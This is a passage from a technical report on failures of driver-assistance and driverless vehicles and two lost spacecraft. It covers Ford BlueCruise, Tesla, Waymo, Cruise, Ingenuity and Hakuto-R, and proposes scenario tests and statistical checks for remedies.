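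The test used one driver in a parked car, so it shows that this mistake can happen but not how often. It also does not prove what the driver in Philadelphia was doing. Her phone records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, and investigators could not examine her phone for other activity.

Euro NCAP's criteria for its highest ratings address all these gaps:

| | Ford's system | Euro NCAP criteria |
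|---|---|---|
| One long glance away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short glances away | Not added together | Detected at 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Forward gaze that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds for repeated glances |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The protocol dates from October 2025, so it is not a fair measure of what was normal in 2022, but it shows that carmakers can now meet stricter criteria. Ford's camera was an improvement on systems that measure only force on the steering wheel and cannot detect where the driver is looking.

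### Speed limits and the emergency-braking switch

BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. With hands on the wheel, the limit was 113 mph, far above the speeds at which Ford expected its sensors to recognise a stationary vehicle reliably.

An optional function, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, adjusted the speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise worked without it. Drivers could also set the function to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. Because the Philadelphia car was going 27 mph over the limit, the NTSB inferred that the function was off. Even with it on, the car could have entered the work zone at 65 mph.

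Applying the correct speed limit in the work zone also depended on perception. Ford's map still listed the usual limit of 55 mph, so the function would have had to read the temporary 45 mph signs. Sign readings took priority over the map. BlueCruise itself did not slow down for work zones or require more attention from the driver there.

The NTSB concluded that emergency braking or a collision warning would have been more likely to help if the Mach-E had been traveling at 45 mph. This is plausible because the car had done well in tests at similar speeds, but it depends on the car detecting the Elantra earlier than it did. If the Mach-E had again detected the Elantra at 15 m and braked at once, the two cars would still have collided at roughly 31 mph.

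Drivers could switch off emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise. The braking was on in both cars, so this option did not contribute to either crash. The NTSB still counts it as a deficiency, and rightly, because it lets drivers turn off a protection while using a system that tends to make them less attentive. The Tempe car's factory emergency braking had also been switched off, though by the developer rather than the driver.

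### Tesla Autopilot and the 2023 recall

Investigators had described this combination years earlier. The NTSB first investigated a fatal crash involving partial automation in 2016, after a Tesla on Autopilot hit an articulated lorry near Williston, Florida. Autopilot measured attention by the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. It was active for 37 minutes of that trip and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

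Three more investigations followed. In 2018 a Tesla hit a stationary fire engine in Culver City, California. Two months later, another hit a crash barrier in Mountain View while its driver was playing a game on his phone. In 2019 a Tesla hit another articulated lorry in Delray Beach, Florida. In each case, the probable cause included driver inattention due to overreliance on the automation.

After the Williston crash, the board asked six carmakers to restrict their systems to suitable roads and to find better ways of checking drivers' attention. Ford did not yet sell a Level 2 system and was not among them, but BlueCruise later included both measures. The cars in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes therefore already had the main remedies proposed in 2017, so designers can learn more from these crashes than from another failure of steering-wheel sensing.

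NHTSA reached a similar conclusion about Tesla. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add more prominent alerts and further checks on Autopilot's use. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It also found 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid.

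At the same time, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the new software had continued to crash, and the agency soon listed 20 such cases. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The 20 crashes alone do not show that the update failed, because judging that requires knowing how far those cars had driven and the crash rate before the update. The opt-in is a clearer weakness, since the drivers most likely to misuse the system are probably the most likely to reject a restriction.

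### Driver responsibility and predictable inattention

The case for holding drivers responsible is substantial. Level 2 systems by definition require drivers to watch the road, and Ford's manual repeats this. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said in January 2026 that today's systems only assist and that "you're driving", according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. An attentive driver would have had time to react in San Antonio, and a sober driver traveling at the legal speed probably would have had time in Philadelphia.

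Ford adds that its system is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, and that they have travelled more than half a billion miles with it. Three deaths in 500 million miles is one per 170 million miles, half the average American death rate used earlier for test mileage. But the comparison is biased in BlueCruise's favour, because drivers use it hands-free only on motorways, which are safer than other roads, and in fairly new cars. Two fatal crashes are also too few to give a reliable rate, and Ford may not know of every crash.

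The condition "if drivers pay attention" is the weakest part of the argument, because automation affects whether they do. The NTSB cites several studies in which drivers did more unrelated tasks, or looked away for longer, with partial automation than without it. In one study of everyday driving, a system that required hands on the wheel warned drivers for letting go every 3.2 miles on average. In another, 12 to 52 per cent of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. This variation suggests that design and marketing influence misuse, although the manufacturers' customers may also differ.

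Ford had its own evidence before the launch. In 2018 it asked more than 40 people to drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system. The Wall Street Journal, which reviewed the company's documents, reports that 80 per cent did not notice the first flashing-light warning to take over. Participants also worried that such a system would make them complacent. In a 2019 study of Ford's own prototype, 60 per cent wrongly believed that the car would return to its lane if it drifted out, and 10 per cent did not respond to the first prompts to take the wheel.

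Ford replied that it had improved the displays and messages before launch, and that nearly all participants in its tests understood the critical features after one drive. This answers the concern about confusion but not the one about complacency. The driver in San Antonio had bought his car new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles and apparently understood BlueCruise well. Long experience of a system that rarely fails may have made him less careful.

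A driver can be to blame for a crash that the manufacturer should have expected. Courts may have to divide the responsibility afterwards, but the designer has to estimate how often drivers will look away and make the system safe enough at that rate. The designer also has to account for drunk driving. About 30 per cent of American traffic deaths from 2020 to 2023 occurred in crashes involving alcohol, so a drunk driver is a predictable user even though no manufacturer intends the car for one. BlueCruise's camera was not designed to detect drunkenness or drowsiness.

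### Tests that pair a scene with a driver state

Developers usually test perception with an attentive driver and test driver monitoring separately, sometimes in a parked car. The simplest complete set of tests combines a clear or blocked lane with an attentive or distracted driver, which gives four cases. Separate tests can cover three of these but miss the fourth, a distracted driver approaching a blocked lane, which is what happened in both Ford crashes.

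A time budget shows whether the driver can serve as a backup in a given scene. In the worst case, the driver looks away just as the stopped car comes into view. The time needed is then the sum of the delay before the alert, the driver's response time, and the time before impact at which full braking must begin. The table uses the simulator study's 2-second response time and the NTSB's braking assumptions.

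| Scene | Stopped car in view for | Time needed, alert after 5 s | Time needed, alert after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio at 75 mph | 12 s | 8.9 s | 6.9 s |
| Philadelphia at 71 mph | 5 s | 8.8 s | 6.8 s |
| Philadelphia at 45 mph | 7.9 s | 8.2 s | 6.2 s |

In San Antonio, either alert would leave enough time, as long as brief glances did not keep resetting it. In Philadelphia, neither alert would leave enough time at 71 mph, so better monitoring alone could not make the driver a reliable backup at that speed. At 45 mph, the three-second alert would be just early enough. The Philadelphia times assume a clear view, but the Genesis blocked the view for part of the approach. Few drivers brake at 1 g, so real systems would need a larger margin, although steering around the car might take less time.

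The findings suggest the following tests, all at night:

| Scene | Driver's behaviour | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car on a straight road, approached at 75 mph | Repeatedly looks at the screen for 1.5 seconds and the road for 0.4 | The system detects the pattern and slows the car if it continues |
| Same scene | Watches the road, with normal mirror checks | The driver has time to avoid the car and receives no distraction alert |
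| In a 45 mph work zone, a car swerves to reveal a stationary one | Looks at a phone above the steering wheel | The system has already detected the phone and reduced speed enough for emergency braking to work |
| Same scene | Holds hands in the same position without a phone | The system gives no phone alert |
| Clear motorway with bridges and overhead signs | Each of the behaviours above | The car does not brake for the bridges or signs |

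Within each of the first two pairs, only the driver's behaviour changes, so engineers can attribute any difference in results to it. The attentive-driver and clear-motorway cases prevent a system from passing by alerting constantly or braking for everything. Engineers should then vary glance length, speed and the lighting of the stopped car together, because a glance pattern that is tolerable at 45 mph may not be at 75 mph.

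On a test track, a trained driver can follow a script for where to look while approaching a soft target, but a driver who expects a stopped car will respond faster than a surprised owner. Researchers can use simulators to test surprised or drunk drivers safely. Neither method reproduces months of uneventful driving, so developers also need records of how owners behave once they trust the system.

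### NHTSA's and Ford's responses

NHTSA opened an investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in January 2025. Hope (2025), in *NHTSA Expands Investigation Into Ford's BlueCruise Hands-Free Tech*, describes this stage as essentially one step from a recall. In a June 2025 request for information, NHTSA (2025) listed four frontal collisions involving Mach-E cars with BlueCruise, including the two fatal ones. The investigation was still open when The Wall Street Journal reported on it in 2026.

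NHTSA also counted 32 crashes and 2,004 other reports, but these cover other Ford vehicles as well. Ford says about three dozen of the reports involved crashes, and that nine of those involved hands-free BlueCruise. Drivers can be wrong in saying that a driver-assistance system was on or that it was off. The driver of a Ford pickup that overturned in Ohio blamed its cruise control, but Ford said the vehicle's data showed that no such system had been active in the previous 20 seconds and that he had fully pressed the accelerator.

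According to Jacobs, Ford told regulators that its safeguards had worked as designed and that most incidents resulted from inattention or misuse. This is a weak defence under ISO 21448, because the standard covers foreseeable misuse even when the system works as designed.

In March 2026, the NTSB concluded that overreliance on the automation had contributed to both crashes (NTSB, 2026). It asked Ford to change the monitoring system so that it adds up short glances and recognises a phone in the driver's line of sight. It also asked for emergency braking to stay on whenever BlueCruise is active and for tighter speed tolerances. These requests apply only to new vehicles, so cars already on the road would keep the old design unless Ford updated them voluntarily or NHTSA obtained a recall.

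The NTSB asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring, recording of data from Level 2 systems and automatic notification of crashes to manufacturers. NHTSA had presented early results of its monitoring research in November 2025. But earlier that year it had dropped a plan to consider new recording rules, so the NTSB classed NHTSA's response to the recording recommendation as unacceptable from the start. NHTSA had also missed a November 2024 legal deadline for a rule on technology to prevent drunk driving.

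Without such records, manufacturers may not learn how people misuse their systems. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later from investigators. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 Level 2 crashes to NHTSA, while Tesla reported 2,439. Much of the gap is probably because Tesla detects a larger share of its crashes. It learned of 83 per cent of its reported cases from data the cars transmitted, whereas Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed.

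## Failures found after driverless cars entered service

Waymo can find its own failures more easily than Ford can, because it owns all its driverless cars and can examine their recordings. Regulators and the public rely on less complete evidence.

| Source | What it can reveal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard logs | What the software detected, predicted and planned | Companies rarely publish them |
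| Mandatory crash reports | Crashes that meet the reporting criteria | Dangerous driving that causes no crash |
| Recall reports | The company's account of a defect and its remedy | Defects that the company has not found or accepted |
| Video from schools, bystanders and television stations | Behaviour that nobody had to report | Places where nobody is filming |

### What companies must report

Companies report crashes involving driverless cars and Level 2 systems to NHTSA under a standing order, most recently amended by NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, a company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and, for example, the crash killed someone, put someone in hospital or involved a pedestrian. Since June 2025, companies have had five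 days instead of one to report serious crashes. According to the Automotive Service Association, they generally no longer have to report driverless-car crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage.

Even the reported crashes are hard to count. NHTSA warns that two companies may report the same crash with different details. Reports can also arrive late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of delayed reports from Tesla, which blamed a problem with its data collection and said the problem had been fixed (NHTSA, 2025).

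The most important missing figure is usually exposure, the number of times the cars encountered the situation. A count of ten illegal passes of stopped school buses doesn't show whether the cars failed in ten of 100 encounters, which would be alarming, or in ten of 100,000, which would be a rare lapse.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American school buses stop in the road to let children on and off. They flash red lights and swing out a stop sign on an arm, and every state requires other vehicles to stop.

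On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side. It passed close to children getting off and then passed the extended stop arm.

Nobody was hurt and there was no crash to report. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media after a local television station broadcast a video, and it opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

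Atlanta's public schools had counted six cases since May in which Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In Austin, Texas, the school district documented 19 cases between the start of the school year and late November. In one of them, a student was still crossing the road when the car drove on. The district told CBS News that it had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, but the company refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*).

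### What the November update changed

Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software had features to keep a car from obstructing "priority vehicles", including public and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After this change, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and drove the car on to clear the road.

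The car had recognised the bus and was giving way to it, so perception in the narrow sense worked. The errors were in prediction and decision-making, and a test that checked only whether the software detected the bus, or whether the car slowed down, would have missed them. Waymo's May 2026 recall involved a similar problem. On faster roads, its cars could detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

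Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault in October while investigating a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped buses. The company installed a fix on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. In December it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. Waymo told NHTSA that the fault had caused no collisions.

The fault explains only some of the incidents. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, but by 1 December the Austin district alone had counted 20. The Atlanta count also goes back to May, three months before the release that Waymo blamed. Any incident before August must have had a different cause, which a fix for the August change might not address.

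### The wrong answer from a remote assistant

Austin's twentieth citation came two weeks after Waymo finished installing the update. Two more incidents followed on 12 and 14 January 2026. The NTSB has published a preliminary account of the 12 January incident, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus on a five-lane road. The bus had stopped on the opposite side with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in a Michigan office who advises driverless cars, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out.

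This incident involved at least three separate weaknesses:

- **Perception:** The question suggests that the software was unsure whether the signals were active, although it was daylight and the lights were flashing.
- **Human error:** The assistant gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet explained why.
- **Decision:** The software treated one answer as enough to proceed past an extended stop arm.

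The November update could have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented this, because the car did not start moving to get out of the bus's way. A second assistant could check any answer that would send a car past a possible school bus, but that would help less if both assistants saw the same poor image.

Five other vehicles passed the bus. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Waymo had said its November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The claim may be true, but it sets a weak standard where human drivers often break the law. Testing it also requires a rate for Waymo's cars and one for human drivers, and Waymo's public recall report gives neither.

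### NHTSA's query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the defect. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because a citation requires someone to notice and record the violation, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

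NHTSA's statement shows that the remedy did not end the violations, but the remedy may still have made them less frequent, because the period after the update was much longer than the period before it. If there were 25 incidents in the nine weeks from mid-September to mid-November 2025 and 30 in the roughly 36 school weeks that followed, most incidents would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen by 70 per cent.

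Those numbers are invented because the real ones are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the query. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had met a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025)). If outsiders had those figures for the periods before and after the update, they could calculate whether the violation rate had fallen.

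### A child hidden by stopped cars in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo had to report the crash because the car hit a pedestrian. NHTSA opened an investigation within five days.

A girl got out of the last of five cars waiting at a stop sign and ran across the road in front of that car, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A large SUV ahead in the queue stood between her and the approaching Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet (12 m) away.

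This is an occlusion case, like the child behind a parked car in the earlier discussion of corner cases. Even a better classifier could not have recognised the girl before she came into view. Until then, the car could only have inferred from the queue, the school and the time of day that a child might appear.

Waymo says that its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her harder (Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*). The company's model of such a driver gave an impact speed of about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of one at 6 mph. At a braking rate of 8 m/s², the difference in impact speed corresponds to braking about a quarter of a second earlier.

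But the comparison assumes that the human driver was also travelling at 17 mph. Under the same braking assumption, a driver who had slowed to 12 mph and reacted as fast as Waymo's modelled human would have stopped before reaching the girl. The model supports Waymo's claim about reaction time but leaves out the choice of speed, which may have mattered more. NHTSA is investigating that choice in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which examines whether the car was appropriately cautious near a school at drop-off time.

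### Cruise's car after the first impact

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It then set off again to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent, an engineering firm commissioned by Cruise, published its technical review in January 2024. It found that the software had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The software then followed its programming and tried to clear the lane, when it would have been safer to stay still. A side camera recorded the woman's lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have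 driven on without checking.

Ordinary collision-avoidance tests end at contact, so they would not reveal this failure. Designers therefore need tests that start with a person under or against the car and require the software to determine that the car must not move.

The case also showed that a company can file a mandatory crash report on time and still omit the fact that engineers at other companies most need. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

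Cruise recalled 950 cars and estimated that, without a fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, the cars would have to drive 30 million miles without a recurrence to show an improvement with 95 per cent confidence, according to the rule of three. Cruise could test the fix much sooner by simulating many collisions with different points of impact.

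### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that relies on cameras. When glare, fog or dust blinds them, separate software should recognise the problem and alert the driver. The alert has to come early, since a driver who trusts the system may not be watching the road.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in poor visibility in October 2024, after four reported crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (NHTSA, 2026), often the last stage before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

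In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise the poor visibility, or gave no alert about it, until immediately before impact. In further crashes revealed by Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The same triggering condition, poor visibility, therefore caused both the detector and the monitor meant to reveal the detector's weakness to fail. The fog detector that Schmidt and colleagues tested had a similar weakness in light fog.

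Tesla updated the monitoring software after the pedestrian's death. It found that the update would have affected three of the nine incidents. In those three, an earlier alert would have helped only if the driver had had time to respond. NHTSA suspects there were more such crashes, because limits in how Tesla stored and labelled its data prevented a consistent search.

Jalopnik argues that Tesla should use other sensors because poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. That claim about visibility is reasonable for radar but too strong for lidar, which fog also impairs.

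The investigation is still open. In the latest published step, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July. The request includes records connected with an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us", according to the Chinese news site Ifeng, which cites the website Electrek. The title suggests that someone at Tesla had discussed radar as a remedy, but the document's contents are not public.

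### Testing a remedy

Tesla's comparison with past crashes is a sensible first test, and Uber did something similar after Tempe. Engineers replay the original event with the old software and then with the new. The old software should fail again, and if it does not, the replay has left out something that mattered. A pass by the new software shows only that it handles that one recorded event.

They then need to vary the scene, as Waymo's experience with closed freeway lanes shows. Waymo stopped using freeways in spring 2026 after its cars had entered closed construction zones, and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. It began installing a fix on 16 June and returned to freeways nine days later, according to NHTSA (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they could still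 enter closed freeway lanes. The cause may have been different the second time, but a wide range of lane closures in the first set of tests would have been more likely to reveal it.

For the school-bus fault, the variants could include:

| Scene | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| The bus is in the same lane, in an oncoming lane or across a side street | The car stays stopped until the lights are off and the arm is in |
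| The bus has just begun to extend its stop arm | The car stops if it safely can |
| Other drivers pass the stopped bus | The car stays where it is |
| A remote assistant wrongly answers that the signals are off | The car does not pass an extended arm without a further check |
| The bus turns off its lights and retracts its arm | The car moves off without a long delay |
| A fire engine needs the lane and no school bus is present | The car clears the way |

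The last two scenes check for side effects. Waymo's fix prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of other vehicles' way, and a carelessly implemented version could leave cars blocking a fire engine.

Engineers should rerun the whole set of tests before every later release, a practice known as regression testing. The features that keep the car from obstructing buses existed before August 2025, but they caused it to drive past school buses only after engineers changed the prediction software. A team that tested only that software could have found its predictions more accurate on average and still released a car with this fault.

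The final step is to measure the failure rate on real roads before and after the update. Suppose the old software passed 20 stopped buses in 2,000 encounters, or 1 per cent. If the new version passes none in its first 300 encounters, the evidence of improvement is weak, because the old version would have had a 5 per cent chance of doing equally well. Five failures in 2,000 encounters with the new version would be much better evidence. If the failure rate had not changed, there would be only about a 1 in 500 chance that five or fewer of the 25 combined failures occurred after the update.

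The comparison also has to be fair. Encounters after the update might take place in summer, when few school buses run, or in a new city with wider roads. Waymo installed its fix over 12 days, so updated and older cars shared the roads for part of that time. A longer overlap would let a company compare both versions in the same weeks and on the same streets, but it would also keep cars with a known fault on the road. When a fault endangers children, the company should update every car at once and accept a less precise comparison.

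Logs can undercount both failures and encounters, because software that fails to recognise a bus may not record the encounter. Cameras on the buses provide a separate count. Suppose the cars' logs show 40 illegal passes, the bus cameras show 20, and 16 appear in both. The logs then include 80 per cent of the passes the cameras recorded. If they include the same share of all passes, the true total is about 50, including six that neither source recorded. This estimate would be too low if conditions such as darkness or heavy rain caused both sources to miss the same passes.

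## A Mars helicopter and a lunar lander lost over untested terrain

Two craft were lost while flying over ground unlike the ground for which engineers had designed or tested their navigation. The Japanese company ispace lost its lunar lander Hakuto-R Mission 1 in April 2023, and NASA's helicopter Ingenuity made its last flight on Mars in January 2024. Neither carried people. Engineers usually have only a partial record of a flight that ends in a crash on another world, but the operators of both craft have published useful explanations.

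### How Ingenuity measured its speed

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) designed Ingenuity to make up to five test flights in 30 days. It made 72 in almost three years, according to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024).

Mars has no satellite navigation, so the helicopter had to work out its own speed. Inertial sensors measured its acceleration and rotation, and the software added up the accelerations. Small errors add up too, so the software corrected them using images from a camera that pointed straight down. Seminar slides from JPL describe how it processed the images:

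1. The software picks out small, distinctive points, such as the edges of pebbles.
2. It finds the same points in later images by comparing patches 11 pixels wide.
3. It discards points that move differently from the rest, such as those on the helicopter's own shadow.

The navigation software then works out which helicopter movement best explains the remaining shifts. In the simplest case, if the helicopter stays level at height *h* and a point below it shifts by a small angle Δθ, in radians, during a time Δ*t*, the helicopter's speed is about *h*Δθ/Δ*t*. At a height of 12 m, a shift of one degree in a tenth of a second means a speed of about 2.1 m/s. If the software cannot find enough points to follow, it cannot use the camera to correct the inertial estimate.

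### Adapting to rough ground

The designers simplified the calculation by having the software treat all the points as lying on flat ground. NASA's *Flight 9 Was a Nail-Biter, but Ingenuity Came Through With Flying Colors* explains why this caused errors over uneven ground. Higher points move across the image faster than lower ones. If the ground is higher on the left than on the right, the image changes much as it would if the helicopter were turning, so the software may estimate the wrong heading.

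Ingenuity's Flight 9, in July 2021, crossed an eroded crater and sloping ground. The team simulated the flight beforehand, slowed the helicopter where it would dip into the crater, and chose a landing area with a radius of 50 m. The helicopter landed 47 m from the centre, only 3 m inside the edge.

In November 2022, the team installed software that used elevation maps to correct the flat-ground assumption and camera images to avoid rocks when landing (NASA's *Flight 34 Was Short But Significant*). These changes dealt with slopes and obstacles but not with a lack of texture, because knowing the height of a sand ripple does not give the camera any more points to track.

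### Flights 70 to 72

On 22 December 2023, Flight 70 crossed the widest stretch of sandy, relatively featureless ground that Ingenuity had flown over, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). The team's chief engineer said at a briefing reported by SpaceNews that the navigation system began to have difficulty but still performed within the range of past flights. On Flight 71, navigation trouble forced an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down with a sideways speed of about 2.5 m/s, five times the speed its designers had allowed for, but showed no obvious damage.

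Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to help the team determine the helicopter's location. Ingenuity climbed to 12 m, hovered and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough points to track. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting.

A rough calculation shows that a small error can spoil a landing. If the software had only inertial data for the last 12 seconds, a constant acceleration error of 0.04 m/s² would have produced a speed error of about 0.5 m/s, the design limit for sideways speed. In Martian gravity, misjudging the helicopter's tilt by about 0.6 degrees would cause that acceleration error.

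In the sequence JPL considers most likely, the helicopter hit the slope of a ripple at high sideways speed, then pitched and rolled. The sudden movement overloaded the spinning blades, and all four snapped about a third of the way in from the tip. The damaged rotor then shook so violently that the rest of one blade came off, and the resulting demand for power cut communications.

The team is less certain about what happened around touchdown than about the loss of tracking, for which it has data recorded in flight. It first thought the blades had struck the ground, but changed its mind because all four had similar breaks. SpaceNews reports that fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71 may have contributed, in which case the blades could have broken just before landing.

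In ISO 21448 terms, the smooth sand was the triggering condition and the navigation system's dependence on texture was the functional insufficiency. Flight 71 was a clear warning, but by then Ingenuity was already among the ripples and could leave only by flying. The team would have had to decide earlier to avoid them.

### Hakuto-R and the crater rim

Hakuto-R measured its altitude with a laser rangefinder. ispace (2023) reports that the lander began its descent from about 100 km on 26 April, Japanese time. When it passed over a crater rim, the ground below dropped by about 3 km and the measured altitude rose sharply. The reading was correct, but it differed so much from the software's estimate that the software treated it as a sensor fault and ignored the rangefinder from then on.

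The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned, and the software calculated that the lander had reached the surface, but it was still about 5 km up. The rest of the descent would have taken 83 minutes at 1 m/s. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell. A fall of 5 km in lunar gravity ends at about 127 m/s, or 460 km/h.

The drop at the rim accounts for about 3 km of the altitude error, and ispace's report does not explain the other 2 km. Drift may have contributed, because without the rangefinder the lander had only its inertial sensors to update its altitude.

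A plausibility filter of this kind compares each measurement, *z*, with the current estimate, *ẑ*, and accepts it only if

|*z* − *ẑ*| ≤ *k*,

where *k* is a limit chosen by the designers. Each accepted measurement pulls the estimate towards the true value. A rejected measurement has no effect, so a large error can last indefinitely.

Suppose *k* is 1 km and, just after the rim, the estimate is 7 km and the rangefinder reads 10 km. The software rejects the reading. After the lander descends another kilometre, the values are 6 km and 9 km. They still differ by 3 km, so the software rejects this reading too. Some filters raise *k* the longer they go without an accepted measurement, because the estimate becomes less certain. Here, that would help only if *k* reached 3 km while the lander still had enough fuel to land.

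Road vehicles have also failed to use correct measurements. Uber's software in Tempe discarded the pedestrian's tracking history, and the Ford in Philadelphia did not brake because a late detection, probably from radar, had too low a confidence.

### A landing site chosen after the design review

The lander's original destination was a plain called Lacus Somniorum. ispace selected it two months before the critical design review of February 2021 and tested the landing there extensively, according to Mehta's *Moon Monday #129*, which cites a briefing by the company's chief technology officer. Only a month before the launch in December 2022, ispace switched to a site inside Atlas crater. The company considered the crater a more interesting destination, according to Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation*.

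ispace called the change of site a major contributing factor. It had run numerous landing simulations, but they did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. Mynavi News' *ispaceには何が足りなかったのか?* (2026) concludes that a wider range of simulations would have revealed the problem. This is convincing, because the simulations already used real terrain data. The engineers did not have to imagine a 3 km cliff, only to simulate a descent over one that was on the map.

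Engineers should therefore reopen the hazard analysis when the operating area changes, even if the vehicle has not. To keep this manageable, they can record the assumptions behind the original tests, such as the largest sudden change in ground height or the fewest points the camera needs to track, and then check each one along the whole new route. Checking only the landing site would not have been enough for Hakuto-R, because the trouble began at the rim. Similarly, in the simulated aircraft taxiing tests, many failures occurred at one short stretch of runway.

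A team can do a new analysis and still miss the property that matters. Ingenuity's team repeatedly studied how new terrain would affect navigation and changed its flight plans and the software, but the changes described above did not solve the problem of smooth sand. The helicopter also reached the sand one flight at a time, so there was no single change of destination to prompt a review.

A team could instead require a review whenever the number of tracked points falls below a set minimum. But with a minimum set at the worst result from earlier flights, Flight 70 would probably not have prompted a review, and after Flight 71 it was too late to avoid the ripples.

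### Testing a filter with true but implausible readings

ispace had a good reason to include the filter, since a lander that trusts a broken rangefinder can also crash. Removing the filter would replace one danger with another. The designers need to test it with both faulty readings and correct readings that look faulty.

| Simulated event | Rangefinder output | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| The ground drops 3 km and the sensor works | Jumps by 3 km, then falls steadily | Accept the new altitude |
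| The ground is level and the sensor develops a constant 3 km error | Jumps by 3 km, then falls steadily | Reject the readings |
| The ground is level and the sensor picks up one stray reflection | Jumps for a single reading | Ignore that reading |
| The ground drops 3 km and the sensor loses its signal | None | Use another source of altitude |

The first two events produce the same rangefinder output but require opposite responses. No value of *k* can pass both tests, so the software needs other information. A terrain map could show that the lander should be crossing a cliff. A second rangefinder would also help if only one had failed, because both readings would jump at a real cliff.

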